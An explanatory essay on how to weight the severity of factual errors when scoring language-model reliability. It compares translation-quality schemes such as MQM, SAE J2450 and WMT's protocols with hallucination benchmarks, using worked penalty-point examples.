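# How to weight the severity of factual errors when scoring language model reliability

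## Why does one error rate not say how bad a model's errors are?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently but are sometimes wrong. A *factual error* is a statement that presents something untrue as fact, such as a wrong date or a court case that never took place. Researchers often call these errors hallucinations, though they use the word in several senses. To measure a model's reliability, they ask it a fixed set of questions, check the answers and publish the percentage that were wrong. People then tend to describe the model by that single figure, its *headline rate*.

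A headline error rate counts every error equally. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, objects that a wrong publication date and a fabricated judicial opinion each add one to the count, although their consequences differ by orders of magnitude. Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe how a lawyer suing an airline filed a document citing a precedent that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge then considered sanctions.

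Translation evaluators faced this problem long before chatbots existed. They sort errors by type, grade each one for severity and add up penalty points. It is much less settled whether the same method works for factual errors.

### What counts as one error

A *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false by itself. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. The *claim-level rate* is the share of claims that are wrong, and the *response-level rate* is the share of whole answers with at least one counted error. The two rates can differ widely. If every answer makes 20 claims and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of the answers contain an error, so the model's maker could truthfully publish an error rate of either 1% or 18%.

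Evaluators disagree about whether one false detail makes a whole answer a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) says it does, however good the rest of the answer is. Under that rule, the paper's annotator found hallucinations in 38.0% of the answers from Gemma-2-9B, 44.7% from Llama-3-8B and 51.0% from Mistral-7B, three small models with public weights. The rate varied more by question set than by model, from about 30% on two of the sets to 72.3% on questions that require several steps of lookup. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), an Arabic benchmark, counts an answer that addresses the main question but adds invented facts as non-hallucinated. It marks the answer separately as partly hallucinated, so the invented facts don't raise its main hallucination rate.

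Whether a claim counts as an error also depends on what it has to agree with. *Factuality* is agreement with the world, and *faithfulness* is agreement with a given source text. Suppose a benchmark asks for the capital of France, its reference answer is "Paris", and the model replies "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The claim about the Seine is true, but the reference does not mention it. The answer therefore fails a strict faithfulness test, which flags any claim that the reference does not support. It passes the factual-correctness test that Valjakka and colleagues define, which flags a claim only if it contradicts the reference or is specific and false. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves "hallucination" for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. Under that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data makes a factual error without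 hallucinating.

People normally want to know about factuality for open questions and faithfulness for summaries and transcriptions. Summaries and transcriptions matter for studying severity because a checker can compare the output with a document and consider what the mistake would have led to.

### How often, what kind, how much it matters

The choices above all concern how often errors occur. Evaluators record the kind of error separately, using an *error typology*, a fixed list of error types with definitions. *Severity*, how much an error matters, is distinct from both frequency and type.

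Knowing what kinds of errors a model makes changes how we interpret its error rate. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed hallucinations in 59 audited entries. Of these, 42.4% involved a shifted numeric threshold, 23.7% got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, and 10.2% involved fabricated attribution, which the study calls the most clinically dangerous type. Most of the errors were near misses, so a model could make far fewer errors overall without reducing the most dangerous ones.

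Errors of the same type can differ in severity. A slight error in a medical threshold may change nothing, while a larger one may decide whether a patient gets a drug, yet both count as numeric errors. Rawte and colleagues therefore labeled each hallucination by both category (wrong numbers, invented people, false quotations and so on) and degree (mild, moderate or alarming).

"Degree" can mean different things. For Rawte and colleagues, an alarming hallucination is one that departs radically from the topic of the prompt. In one of their examples, the Eiffel Tower celebrates the centenary of the "European Civil War" instead of the French Revolution, an absurd error that would hurt almost nobody. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sensibly reports frequency and severity separately, with an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades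 another model's output) assigning severity from 1 to 5. Its severity scores rise as the model's claims become firmer and its fabrications more elaborate, so a long invented description of a photograph's background could score higher than a brief mistake about a dose. Scales like these usefully measure how wild an error is, but they are a poor guide to how much harm it does.

Translation schemes mostly use "severity" to mean something closer to how an error affects the reader's use of the text. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, the glossary of a widely used translation scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), defines a *severity level* as one of a small set of grades that run from neutral to critical. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, describes a minor error as one that does not affect whether the reader can use or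 understand the text. A major error does affect this, and a critical error makes the text unfit for use.

These definitions are harder to apply than they look because the grade depends on the reader. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that annotation labels classify the text, while harm depends on what the reader does with it. A hedged falsehood that the reader notices and ignores can get the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on. An annotator who labels a claim "critical" is therefore predicting what a typical reader will do with it, usually without being told who that reader is.

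### Reiter's objection to yes-or-no scoring

In his September 2025 essay *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Ehud Reiter criticises the habit of treating hallucination as a property that a statement either has or lacks. Reiter, who studies computer-generated text at the University of Aberdeen, gives the example of software that summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient. If the summary falsely reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same error about the patient's wife will probably not change the patient's care. A yes-or-no benchmark counts one hallucination in either case.

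The example simplifies a case from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022). Five general practitioners checked notes on 57 mock consultations and tagged an error as critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability. One note, written by a doctor rather than a machine, described the patient's vomit as mainly bilious and recorded that the wife and children were vomiting too. The patient had vomited but had not mentioned bile, and only one child had been sick. The study grades the line about the patient as critical and the line about the family as noncritical.

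Both grades are debatable. The senior clinician who reviewed the note thought "bilious" might be its author's habitual wording. The patient had come in with diarrhoea a few days after a takeaway meal, so illness in the family could well be a clue to the cause. Reiter's contrast still holds, since most people would rather have the wife's symptoms wrong than the patient's. But these doubts show that the severity of an error depends on how someone will use the claim, which can't be judged from the sentence alone.

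Reiter's other case comes from tourism. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, took 60 passages that crowd workers had flagged as errors in short hotel descriptions and estimated how much each would harm the business. Thirty-two contained no error. Of the 28 that did, 13 would probably draw no complaint, 13 might draw a complaint but no request for compensation, and 2 were likely to bring a demand for compensation or serious damage to the firm's reputation. An evaluation could report all 28 errors or only the last 2, which are the ones a hotel booking site would mostly care about.

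Reiter concludes that a system with fewer damaging hallucinations may be preferable even if it has more hallucinations overall. (Reiter would also count literally true statements that mislead the reader, which raises separate difficulties.) The conclusion is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how many harmless errors one should accept to avoid a damaging one.

### Two models

Some invented numbers make the difficulty concrete. Suppose that evaluators grade every error two models make and get these counts per 1,000 responses.

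| Severity level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | 40 |
| Major | 10 | 15 |
| Critical | 1 | 4 |
| All errors | 111 | 59 |
| Major or worse | 11 | 19 |

A wrong publication date might count as a minor error, a wrong filing deadline as major and an invented court ruling as critical. On a plain count, model B is better, with 59 errors against model A's 111. If each error falls in a different response, the response-level error rates are 5.9% for B and 11.1% for A. Without the minor errors, A is better, with 11 errors against B's 19.

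The two comparisons differ in their *severity threshold*, the lowest severity level at which an error counts toward the reported rate. Translation evaluators vary this threshold in practice. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) uses the same human ratings to divide segments into good and bad twice, first counting a segment as bad if it has any penalty points, then only if it has five or more, the penalty for an ordinary major error. The second cut-off applies to the segment's total, so five ordinary minor errors also make a segment bad.

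The ranking of real models can change in the same way. In *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), four models transcribed 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics three times each, and the content they invented was sorted into three tiers. GPT-5.6 produced fewer inventions in total than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,771 to 1,837. But Gemini produced fewer in the most dangerous tier, invented medications and wrong active ingredients, with 530 to GPT-5.6's 600. Gemini's count is still lower, 1,363 to 1,390, when the middle tier of other clinical values is added. GPT-5.6 has the lower total only because it invented fewer administrative details, which the paper describes as "wrong, not dangerous".

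The gaps in the two larger sums are 4% or less, and 200 prescriptions are too few to settle a ranking on margins that small. The top tier also mixes different kinds of error. Most of its entries give the wrong active ingredient, which the model has to infer from the brand name, for a drug that is on the page. Fewer are drugs that appear nowhere on the page. Still, current models show the pattern that Reiter described, and a blended count would hide it.

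### Putting a price on each level

A threshold is a blunt tool. Set it at "major" and A's 100 minor errors vanish from the record, while a critical error counts the same as a major one. The usual remedy in translation is a *severity weight*, a number of penalty points for each error of a given level. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results gives the *penalty total*:

penalty total = (minor errors × minor weight) + (major errors × major weight) + (critical errors × critical weight)

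The ranking depends only on the *weight ratios*, meaning how many minor errors count as much as one major or one critical error. Doubling all the weights doubles both totals, so the ranking stays the same.

With weights of 1, 5 and 10, model A gets 100 + 50 + 10 = 160 penalty points and model B gets 40 + 75 + 40 = 155, so B does slightly better. If the weight of a critical error rises from 10 to 25 and the labels stay the same, A gets 175 points and B gets 215, so A does better by a wider margin.

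Both sets of weights are used for translation, and researchers credit both to MQM. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2024) uses 1, 5 and 10 as the weights MQM suggests. *LQM* (2026) takes 1, 5 and 25 from what it calls MQM's original scoring equation. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation has a third set, 50, 150 and 1,500, which makes one critical error count as much as 30 minor ones. A would also do better under that set, with 8,000 penalty points to 10,250.

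A plain count of errors is also a penalty total, with every weight equal to 1, so using it still means choosing weights. It looks neutral only because nobody had to write the weights down. It penalizes the invented court ruling and the wrong publication date equally, which is about the least defensible weighting anyone could pick.

If a minor error counts for 1 point and a major error for 5, the two models tie when a critical error counts for 11⅔. Someone who thinks a critical error is as bad as 11 minor ones should choose B, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 12 should choose A. It is hard to imagine anyone having a firm view on whether 11 or 12 is right, and no one can settle it from the error counts, so the weights need some other basis.

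## How do translation quality schemes turn errors into a score?

Translation buyers began scoring errors to decide whether to accept a delivery. Many companies wrote their own rules for this in the 1990s, when software translation became a separate business, and two attempts at a common standard caught on. The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA) produced the LISA QA Model for software and its documentation and last updated it in 2006. SAE International, which writes standards for the car industry, issued SAE J2450 in 2001 for vehicle service information. According to *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, by Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit, people soon applied both schemes well beyond their original fields.

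According to Schütz (1999), J2450 came from a task force that SAE set up in 1997 so that carmakers could compare the translations they received. The standard sorts errors into seven categories, each with one weight for serious errors and another for minor ones. *J2450*, a guide from the translation company EC Innovations, lists 5 points for a serious wrong term and 2 for a minor one, and 4 or 2 points for a syntactic error or an omission. Numbers and proper names count as terms, so a wrong figure in a repair manual falls in the category with the heaviest weight. The evaluator adds up the points, and a high total means a poor translation.

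J2450 also requires evaluators to label an error serious when they cannot tell whether it is serious or minor, as Milestone Localization's *Introduction to SAE J2450* explains. This makes the labels more cautious before any weights are applied. SAE International's *J2450_201608 Translation Quality Metric* (2016) states that the standard does not measure style and so does not suit marketing texts or owner's manuals.

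Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit thought that any single fixed metric was a mistake, since it would hold a literary work and a weather bulletin to the same standard. Their alternative was MQM, a catalogue of error types from which evaluators choose. An EU-funded project called QTLaunchPad developed it after analyzing more than twenty existing schemes. In November 2013 MQM listed 108 error types, and its designers expected most users to pick no more than twelve. Users can also set the weights, though MQM supplies defaults.

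The MQM Council, a volunteer group of specialists, has developed the framework since 2016. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) presents its current scoring models. W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* now also works on the framework, and one of its stated purposes is to update it for the effects of language models.

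The same method also appears in an international standard, ISO's *Translation services* (2024), usually known as ISO 5060:2024. It has clauses on error types, error type weights, severity levels, critical errors and repeated errors. Its sample scorecards are in an informative annex, so they illustrate the method but are not mandatory.

### What the severity levels mean

MQM normally has four severity levels, which Lommel and colleagues define by how an error affects the use of the text:

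- *Neutral*: a change that the evaluator merely prefers, or an error that is not the translator's fault. It carries no penalty.
- *Minor*: an error with limited impact on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose.
- *Major*: an error that seriously affects any of these, because significant meaning is lost or changed or because the error is in a highly visible or important place.
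- *Critical*: an error that makes the entire text unfit for its purpose or poses a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

Only the critical level explicitly mentions harm, and it also covers translations that are unfit for purpose. A leaflet with a dangerous dose and a leaflet that nobody can read therefore both contain critical errors. The major level includes both errors with consequences and errors that are embarrassing. The LISA model does the same, according to XTRF's *Add a LISA evaluation*, a help page for translation-management software. It counts an error as major if it affects the meaning or appears on the cover or in the table of contents. That makes sense for a company that cares how its product looks, but a misspelled word on a cover rarely misleads anyone.

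The meaning of the labels has also changed over time. In the 2013 version of MQM, an error was critical if it made a portion of the text unfit for purpose. Now it must either make the entire text unfit or pose a risk of serious harm. Counts of critical errors from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

The right severity level also depends on the project, and *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, notes that the same error may be critical in one project and minor or neutral in another. In MQM, the client and the translator therefore agree on a specification that covers things like the purpose and audience of the text. Benchmarks of general questions usually have no specification, but their authors could write one. The tutorial allows evaluators to make an educated guess at a missing specification. Benchmark authors could likewise tell annotators to grade every medical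 answer as if the reader were a patient with no doctor at hand.

### From penalty points to a pass or a fail

MQM's penalty total includes an *error type weight* as well as the severity weight. It is 1 by default. A client with legal texts might raise it for accuracy errors, and a client with advertisements might raise it for style errors. The formula is:

penalty total = sum of (number of errors × severity weight × error type weight)

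*Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a later part of the tutorial, gives an example in which a minor error has a severity weight of 1 and a major error 5. Three minor errors of a type with weight 1 add 3 points to the penalty, two major errors of a type with weight 2 add 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, and seven minor errors of another type with weight 1 add 7, for a total of 30.

Thirty points would be terrible for a paragraph and trivial for a book. The evaluator therefore divides by the number of words in the sample and scales the result to 1,000 words:

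points per 1,000 words = (penalty total ÷ words in the sample) × 1,000

The *raw score* uses the same division:

raw score = 100 − (penalty total ÷ words in the sample) × 100

In the MQM Council's worked example, 30 points in a sample of 1,923 words amount to 15.6 points per 1,000 words, which gives a raw score of 98.44.

The raw score is only loosely the share of the text that is free of errors, although Lommel and colleagues describe it that way. A critical error can be a single wrong word, but it adds 25 penalty points under the default weights. Forty critical errors in 1,000 words therefore bring the raw score down to 0, and one more makes it negative.

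A bigger practical problem is that raw scores crowd together just below 100. In XTRF's software, which uses the same formula, a score of 98 means "medium quality" and a text that needs numerous changes. Mistakes in scoring are also easy to miss on such a scale. XTRF's own example assigns 3 penalty points to each of two major errors, although the same page sets the weight at 5. The correct weight would lower the score only from 98 to 97.6.

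The MQM Council's answer is *calibration*, which stretches the narrow range of scores that matter to the client. The client decides how many points per 1,000 words are acceptable and chooses a pass mark that looks sensible. The rest is arithmetic:

scaling factor = (100 − pass mark) ÷ points allowed per 1,000 words

calibrated score = 100 − (points per 1,000 words × scaling factor)

In the Council's example the client allows 20 points per 1,000 words and wants a pass mark of 85. The scaling factor is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. Multiplying 15.6 by 0.75 gives 11.7, so the calibrated score is 88.3 and the translation passes. A text with exactly 20 points per 1,000 words would score 85 and just pass.

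Dividing by words works well for translation because evaluators usually count the words of the source text, which the translator can't change. But the length of a chatbot's answers depends on the chatbot. If it makes the same errors in answers that are twice as long, its points per 1,000 words fall by half, although it misleads users just as often. Dividing by the number of claims has a similar weakness, since adding true but trivial claims to an answer lowers the points per claim. Dividing by the number of questions avoids both problems, because the model can't change how many it is asked.

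These formulas also need a fair amount of text. According to the tutorial, samples should be 500 to 5,000 words long, and those under 250 words are unsuitable. Above 5,000 words, readers seem to tolerate fewer errors per page, which a linear formula doesn't account for. Many chatbot answers are shorter than 250 words, so it makes sense to calculate this kind of score for a large pool of answers but very little sense to do so for a single one.

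### What calibration measures

Lommel and colleagues suggest setting the number of points allowed by asking clients how many minor errors a 1,000-word sample could contain and still pass, and then how many major errors. In their illustrations, a buyer of legal translation allows 5 points per 1,000 words, while a buyer of translated technical help that users write for each other allows 28.

Suppose both buyers set the pass mark at 85 and receive the text with 15.6 points per 1,000 words. It fails for the legal buyer with a score of 53.2 and passes for the other with 91.6. The calibrated score measures how a text compares with what its buyer will tolerate, and a buyer may tolerate errors because they are harmless, or because the buyer is in a hurry or paying little.

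Calibration doesn't change how models rank against each other. The evaluator would apply the same allowance and pass mark to every model, so the model with fewer points per 1,000 words would always score higher. Any ranking errors caused by wrong severity weights would therefore remain after calibration.

Lommel and colleagues use the answers to the Council's two questions to set the allowance, but evaluators could make better use of them by also checking the weights. In another of the paper's examples, the client would accept either 10 minor errors or 2 major ones per 1,000 words, which implies that one major error is as bad as five minor ones. If the client would accept 10 minor errors or only 1 major one, the implied weight ratio is 10. Evaluators would still be measuring tolerance, but it would be the tolerance of someone who is affected by the errors.

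A calibrated score can also hide a critical error in a long text. If a 2,000-word translation has one critical error, with a weight of 25, and no other flaws, it has 12.5 penalty points per 1,000 words. Under the Council's example settings it scores 90.6, which is better than the 88.3 above. This is presumably why, as Lommel and colleagues note, many evaluation systems automatically fail a text for a single critical error. The rule suits individual translations, but on a benchmark with thousands of questions, almost any model will make at least one critical error. The rule would therefore fail nearly all of them without showing which were worse.

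### The weights side by side

The European Parliament's translation directorate multiplies an error type's weight by 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major error and 1,500 for a critical error. It scores a sample by starting from 100 and subtracting 100 × penalty total ÷ number of characters, and it treats any sample shorter than 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500. In such a sample, if the error type has a weight of 1, a critical error deducts exactly 100 marks, a major error 10 and a minor error about 3. The directorate probably wanted one critical error to reduce the mark on a short text to zero. If so, the 1,500 was chosen to fail the text, not to estimate how much worse a critical error is.

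The scale for legal texts in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (Prieto Ramos, 2023) is much flatter, with 1 point for a minor error, 2 for a significant one, 3 for a major one and 5 for a critical one. One example of a significant error gives 2005 instead of 2004 in the first of several references to the date when a legal change took effect. The critical example turns $870,941 in interest into 870.94 million dollars. On points alone, this thousandfold error would be only as bad as five slips in verb agreement, and in a 1,000-word text it would leave the translation "borderline". The framework can also disqualify a translation for a critical error, and it penalizes such errors mainly through this rule rather than through points.

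The last scheme in the table comes from machine translation research. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted MQM for people rating the output of machine translation systems. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, adopted the approach the same year for the human ratings in its competitions between systems.

| Scheme | Neutral | Minor | Major | Critical | Minor errors per critical error |
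|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA QA Model, and MQM in 2013 | – | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| MQM default in 2024 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 0 | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 30 |
| Prieto Ramos | – | 1 | 3 (2 if "significant") | 5 | 5 |
| SAE J2450, wrong term | – | 2 | 5 ("serious") | – | – |
| SAE J2450, syntactic error or omission | – | 2 | 4 ("serious") | – | – |
| WMT scheme of Freitag and colleagues | 0 | 1 (0.1 for punctuation) | 5 | – (25 for a garbled segment) | – |

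The schemes rank the severity levels in the same order but agree on little else. A critical error counts as much as 5 minor ones in one scheme and 30 in another. The increases between levels also differ. In the LISA model, the weight rises fivefold from minor to major and then only doubles from major to critical. In the European Parliament's scheme, it triples and then rises tenfold.

Differences of this size are enough to reverse the ranking of the two invented models, A and B.

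### Where the numbers come from

Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit took MQM's first default weights of 1, 5 and 10 from the LISA model, and called it an "unresolved issue" whether these numbers are valid in general. When Freitag and colleagues wrote in 2021, MQM's recommended weight for a major error was 10. By 2024 the default for a major error was 5 again, and the default for a critical error was 25.

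Researchers credit both 1-5-10 and 1-5-25 to MQM because its default weights changed. The first set was the default in 2013, and the second is the default now. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on building reference translations for WMT, still uses 1, 5 and 10 and calls them the MQM weighting.

Unlike the others, Freitag and colleagues ran an experiment to choose a weight. They had professional translators mark the errors in output from the 2020 WMT competition, for English to German and Chinese to English. For each language pair, the translators rated ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people. The researchers fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error.

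For each weight, they tested how stable the ranking was by resampling, which means repeatedly recalculating it on random parts of the data. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart.

That is a sensible way to choose a weight for a competition, where organizers want a ranking that another batch of sentences would reproduce. But it doesn't measure how much worse a major error is for the reader. With different systems in the competition, the best weight might have been 3 or 8, even though the errors would have been just as harmful.

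Choosing weights to keep scores stable can conflict with choosing them to reflect harm. Suppose model A made 100 minor errors, 10 major ones and 1 critical one. Under weights of 1, 5 and 25, the critical error contributes 25 of the model's 175 points. If errors occur independently, a count that averages *n* typically varies by about the square root of *n* from sample to sample, so counts of rare errors vary a lot relative to their size. The minor errors then add about 10 points of random variation, the major errors about 16 and the critical error 25. Because variances add, the critical error accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance in A's total.

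Someone who wanted only a stable ranking would therefore give critical errors a low weight simply because they are rare. A higher weight can help tell systems apart, but only if they clearly differ in how many critical errors they make. A larger sample is a better way to stabilize the ranking than a lower weight.

Freitag and colleagues did not have this problem because they left out the critical level. They thought that its definition often depends on context and that the line between major and critical would be highly subjective in a test covering many kinds of text. They expected raters to find it easier to tell true errors from small imperfections than to separate major errors from critical ones.

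The decision was reasonable for general translation, but it works poorly for factual errors because an invented court ruling and a wrong filing deadline would both count as major. If each critical error by the two hypothetical models adds 5 penalty points, the same as a major one, A has 155 points and B has 135. B then looks better even though it made four times as many critical errors.

In the WMT scheme, 25 is the penalty for a segment (usually a sentence or a short paragraph) that is too garbled for raters to pick out individual errors. It is unrelated to MQM's critical level. Raters could mark at most five errors in a segment, so 25 is also the most that a segment could lose through major errors. Minor punctuation errors, which software can easily correct, have a weight of 0.1, and the researchers wanted them mainly to break ties. Leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma" changes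 the meaning, so it counts as a major error and carries the full 5-point penalty.

Among these sources, Lommel and colleagues come closest to justifying the weights by harm. They argue that weights should rise exponentially because risk and impact grow from one level to the next. In their default scale, each step up from minor multiplies the weight by 5. But they offer no data on injuries, lawsuits or financial losses to show that risk grows fivefold, or that it grows by the same factor at both steps. Their surveys asked quality specialists how many errors they would tolerate in samples of various lengths, so the answers don't show how much harm the errors cause.

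The LISA weights make a critical error only twice as bad as a major one. That is hard to reconcile with XTRF's version of the critical level, which includes errors that can injure the user. A steeper scale fits that definition better, but it doesn't follow that 25 is the right number.

### How WMT scores translations now

WMT has largely stopped using severity weights to rank systems. In 2025 it used MQM for two language pairs and a simpler protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for fourteen. An ESA annotator highlights each error and labels it minor or major, without naming its type, then gives the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. No formula links the marked errors to this score, which WMT (2025) describes as a direct assessment "primed" by marking them.

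WMT (2026) announced a contrastive, ESA-based human evaluation for 2026 and compared automatic metrics with the resulting scores. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a protocol. Annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, mark the minor and major errors in each, and score each in steps of 5. The researchers then rank the systems by average score. In a trial with English-to-Japanese translations, showing three at a time instead of one cut the average annotation time from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds per segment.

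ESA avoids arguments over weights by leaving the trade-off to the annotator. An annotator who gives 40 to a fluent translation with one terrible error and 75 to a clumsy but accurate one has judged severity, but nobody else can tell what weight ratio that judgment implies. The same annotator may also apply a different ratio to the next document.

The written guidance limits this freedom, but it concerns meaning, naturalness and the amount of correction needed. In the protocol Zouhar and colleagues describe, a score between 45 and 60 means that the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision before use. A biography with one wrong dose would need very little revision. Anyone who used ESA to score factual errors would have to write new guidance based on what could happen to a person who believed the answer.

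An overall score is also hard to adapt to a different use. Freitag and colleagues argue that a full list of marked errors is more valuable than any one score, because people can derive different scores from it depending on which errors matter for their purpose. A hospital and a travel site could apply their own weights to the same labeled errors, but only if the labels record the distinctions both need. With WMT's two severity levels, the hospital could not separate a dangerous error from one that is merely serious.

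## Do the error types used for translation fit factual claims?

MQM's designers wrote its error types for comparing a translation with its original. The clearest example is *accuracy*. Lommel and colleagues explain that accuracy in MQM means proper correspondence to the source text, not factual correctness.

Accuracy in MQM is a form of faithfulness to the source text. Suppose an English text says that Marie Curie was born in Paris, although she was born in Warsaw. A French translation that repeats the mistake is accurate under MQM, but one that says Warsaw contains an accuracy error because the translator changed the meaning. MQM has a type for hallucinations by machine translation software, but it is a subtype of mistranslation, so it also concerns a mismatch with the source.

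### Verity, the closest MQM came to factual correctness

Early versions of MQM had another category that fit factual claims better. *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013), a draft list of error types, has three core categories: accuracy, fluency and *Verity*. Verity concerns the relationship between a text and its world. If a text says a car has a feature it lacks, that is a Verity error even if the sentence is translated well.

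The draft that W3C's community group published in October 2018 describes Verity in two different ways. Its introduction says Verity is about whether content suits the target country and audience. The formal entry repeats the 2013 definition, which covers statements that "contradict the world of the text". Most of the examples fit the introduction better. In one, a British car manual puts the steering wheel on the right, which is wrong for American cars. In another, a service manual omits steps, so nobody can complete the procedure. Every sentence in that manual could be true, and the omission would be a fault even if nobody translated the manual.

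Verity could catch false statements that accuracy misses, but it tests claims against the world that the text assumes. According to the 2013 list, that world need not be the real one. In fiction, propaganda or marketing, a claim may be false in reality but true in the world of the text. Propaganda that is consistent with its own assumptions would therefore pass.

Annotators also had to choose accuracy whenever an error could count as either accuracy or Verity. If a translator added a feature that the car lacks, the mistake was marked as an addition, a type of accuracy error. A false claim copied from the original counted under Verity. The Verity count therefore excluded false statements that translators had introduced.

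MQM's designers didn't expect everyone to use Verity. Their sample metric for machine-translated software support pages omits it because they presume the original pages are correct and consider checking them impractical. That is reasonable when a technical writer has already checked the original, but a chatbot that answers from memory has no checked original to rely on.

Later versions of the category focus less on truth and more on whether the text suits its audience. W3C's *MQM Top Level (2020-06-06)* (2020) calls the category "Verity (Locale appropriateness)" and lists one subtype, culture-specific references, although that list focuses on a subset of MQM. An undated W3C glossary still includes factual errors in the category.

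MQM 2.0, the current version, has seven main categories. The closest to Verity seems to be *audience appropriateness*, which Smartling's *What is MQM* defines as content that is "invalid or inappropriate" for the target country or audience. LILT's translation software also has an audience appropriateness category and none called Verity. "Invalid" could perhaps cover a false statement, but an annotator who found one in a faithful translation would have no obvious category for it.

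### Moving the types over one by one

The other types are easier to reuse when there is a source text, as there is for a summary or an answer based on a document. An open question, such as "Who discovered radium?", has no source text.

| MQM type | In translation | In a summary or an answer based on a document | In an answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Misrepresents the source | Misrepresents the document | No source to misrepresent, but subtypes such as wrong dates and names still work |
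| Addition | Content absent from the source | A claim absent from the document, which may still be true | Would apply to every sentence |
| Omission | Source content is missing | An error only if the reader needed the content | Becomes an incomplete answer |
| Terminology | Not the expected or required term | A factual error only if the term changes the meaning | Same, with the usage of the field as the only guide |

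Mistranslation is the translation error type that best fits factual claims. In the 2013 list's example, a source text warns against doses of a medicine above 200 mg, and the translation warns against doses below 200 mg. A summary of the same text could contain the same mistake, and an annotator would find it in the same way. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says the regulator rejected it.

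MQM's subtypes of mistranslation are also useful for open questions. They include a wrong number (a part is 147 mm long instead of 124 mm) and a wrong entity (Dublin in Ireland instead of Dublin, Ohio). Annotators can keep these labels but check claims against evidence about the world instead of a source text. They have to find that evidence themselves, so two annotators who consult different reference works may disagree about a date that both would have judged correctly with a source text.

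Addition is a harder error type to apply. In an example from a comment under Reiter's essay, a patient's record mentions type 1 diabetes, so a summary can safely add that the patient depends on insulin, because that follows from the diagnosis. If the record says type 2, the same addition is a hallucination unless the record supports it elsewhere. An annotator needs medical knowledge to tell the two cases apart. For answers to open questions, addition is useless as an error type because there is no source text, so every sentence would count as an addition.

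Omission needs more adjustment, since a 100-word summary of a 2,000-word document leaves out most of it on purpose. MQM already allows for intentional omissions. Suppose an English text about Hungary explains that Hungarians put the family name first. Under the 2013 list, a translator into Hungarian can drop the explanation without penalty, because every educated reader will know it. The specification determines what counts as an omission, so a benchmark could list the facts each summary must contain, such as a patient's allergies.

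For open questions, the better match is *completeness*, which used to be a subtype of Verity. In the 2018 draft, omission covers content that the translator left out, while completeness covers content that the original should have included. The draft's example is instructions for restarting a diesel generator that leave out a crucial step. If a chatbot gave the same instructions with every other step correct, an evaluator who checked the answer claim by claim would find no error, even if following it could injure someone.

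The terminology category fits factual claims worst, because a terminology error need not make a statement false. According to the 2018 draft, translating the bank of a river into Spanish as *banco*, a financial institution, is a mistranslation. Writing *ribera* when the client's term list requires *orilla* is a terminology error, even though both words can mean riverbank. Similarly, replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" in a medical summary would at most break a style rule, while "cardiac arrest" would name a different condition. A factual score should count "cardiac arrest" as a misrepresentation and ignore "heart attack".

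### Errors that have no good match

Some of the most important errors in chatbot answers fit the translation error types poorly. For an invented source, the closest type in the 2018 draft is a broken link or cross-reference, which points to "an incorrect or nonexistent location". This type belongs under fluency, together with spelling, and one of the draft's examples is a link to a government page that has moved. An invented court ruling would therefore get the same label as a dead link.

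A typology for factual claims should separate sources that don't exist from real sources that don't support the claim. Someone who looks up a cited court ruling may become suspicious if they can't find it, but if it exists, they may stop there without checking that it supports the claim.

MQM also classes contradictions as fluency errors. Reiter mentions a consultation summary that says there is no family history of bowel issues and also that the patient's father had colon cancer. One of the statements must be false, even if the annotator can't tell which. An evaluator who borrowed only MQM's accuracy types would have no label for the contradiction.

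The 2018 draft notes under Verity that a statement can be true in one country and false in another. A statement can also be true one year and false the next. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts outdated information in a model's memory as a kind of hallucination, while HalluLens does not. In either case, annotators need a fixed date against which to judge the answers.

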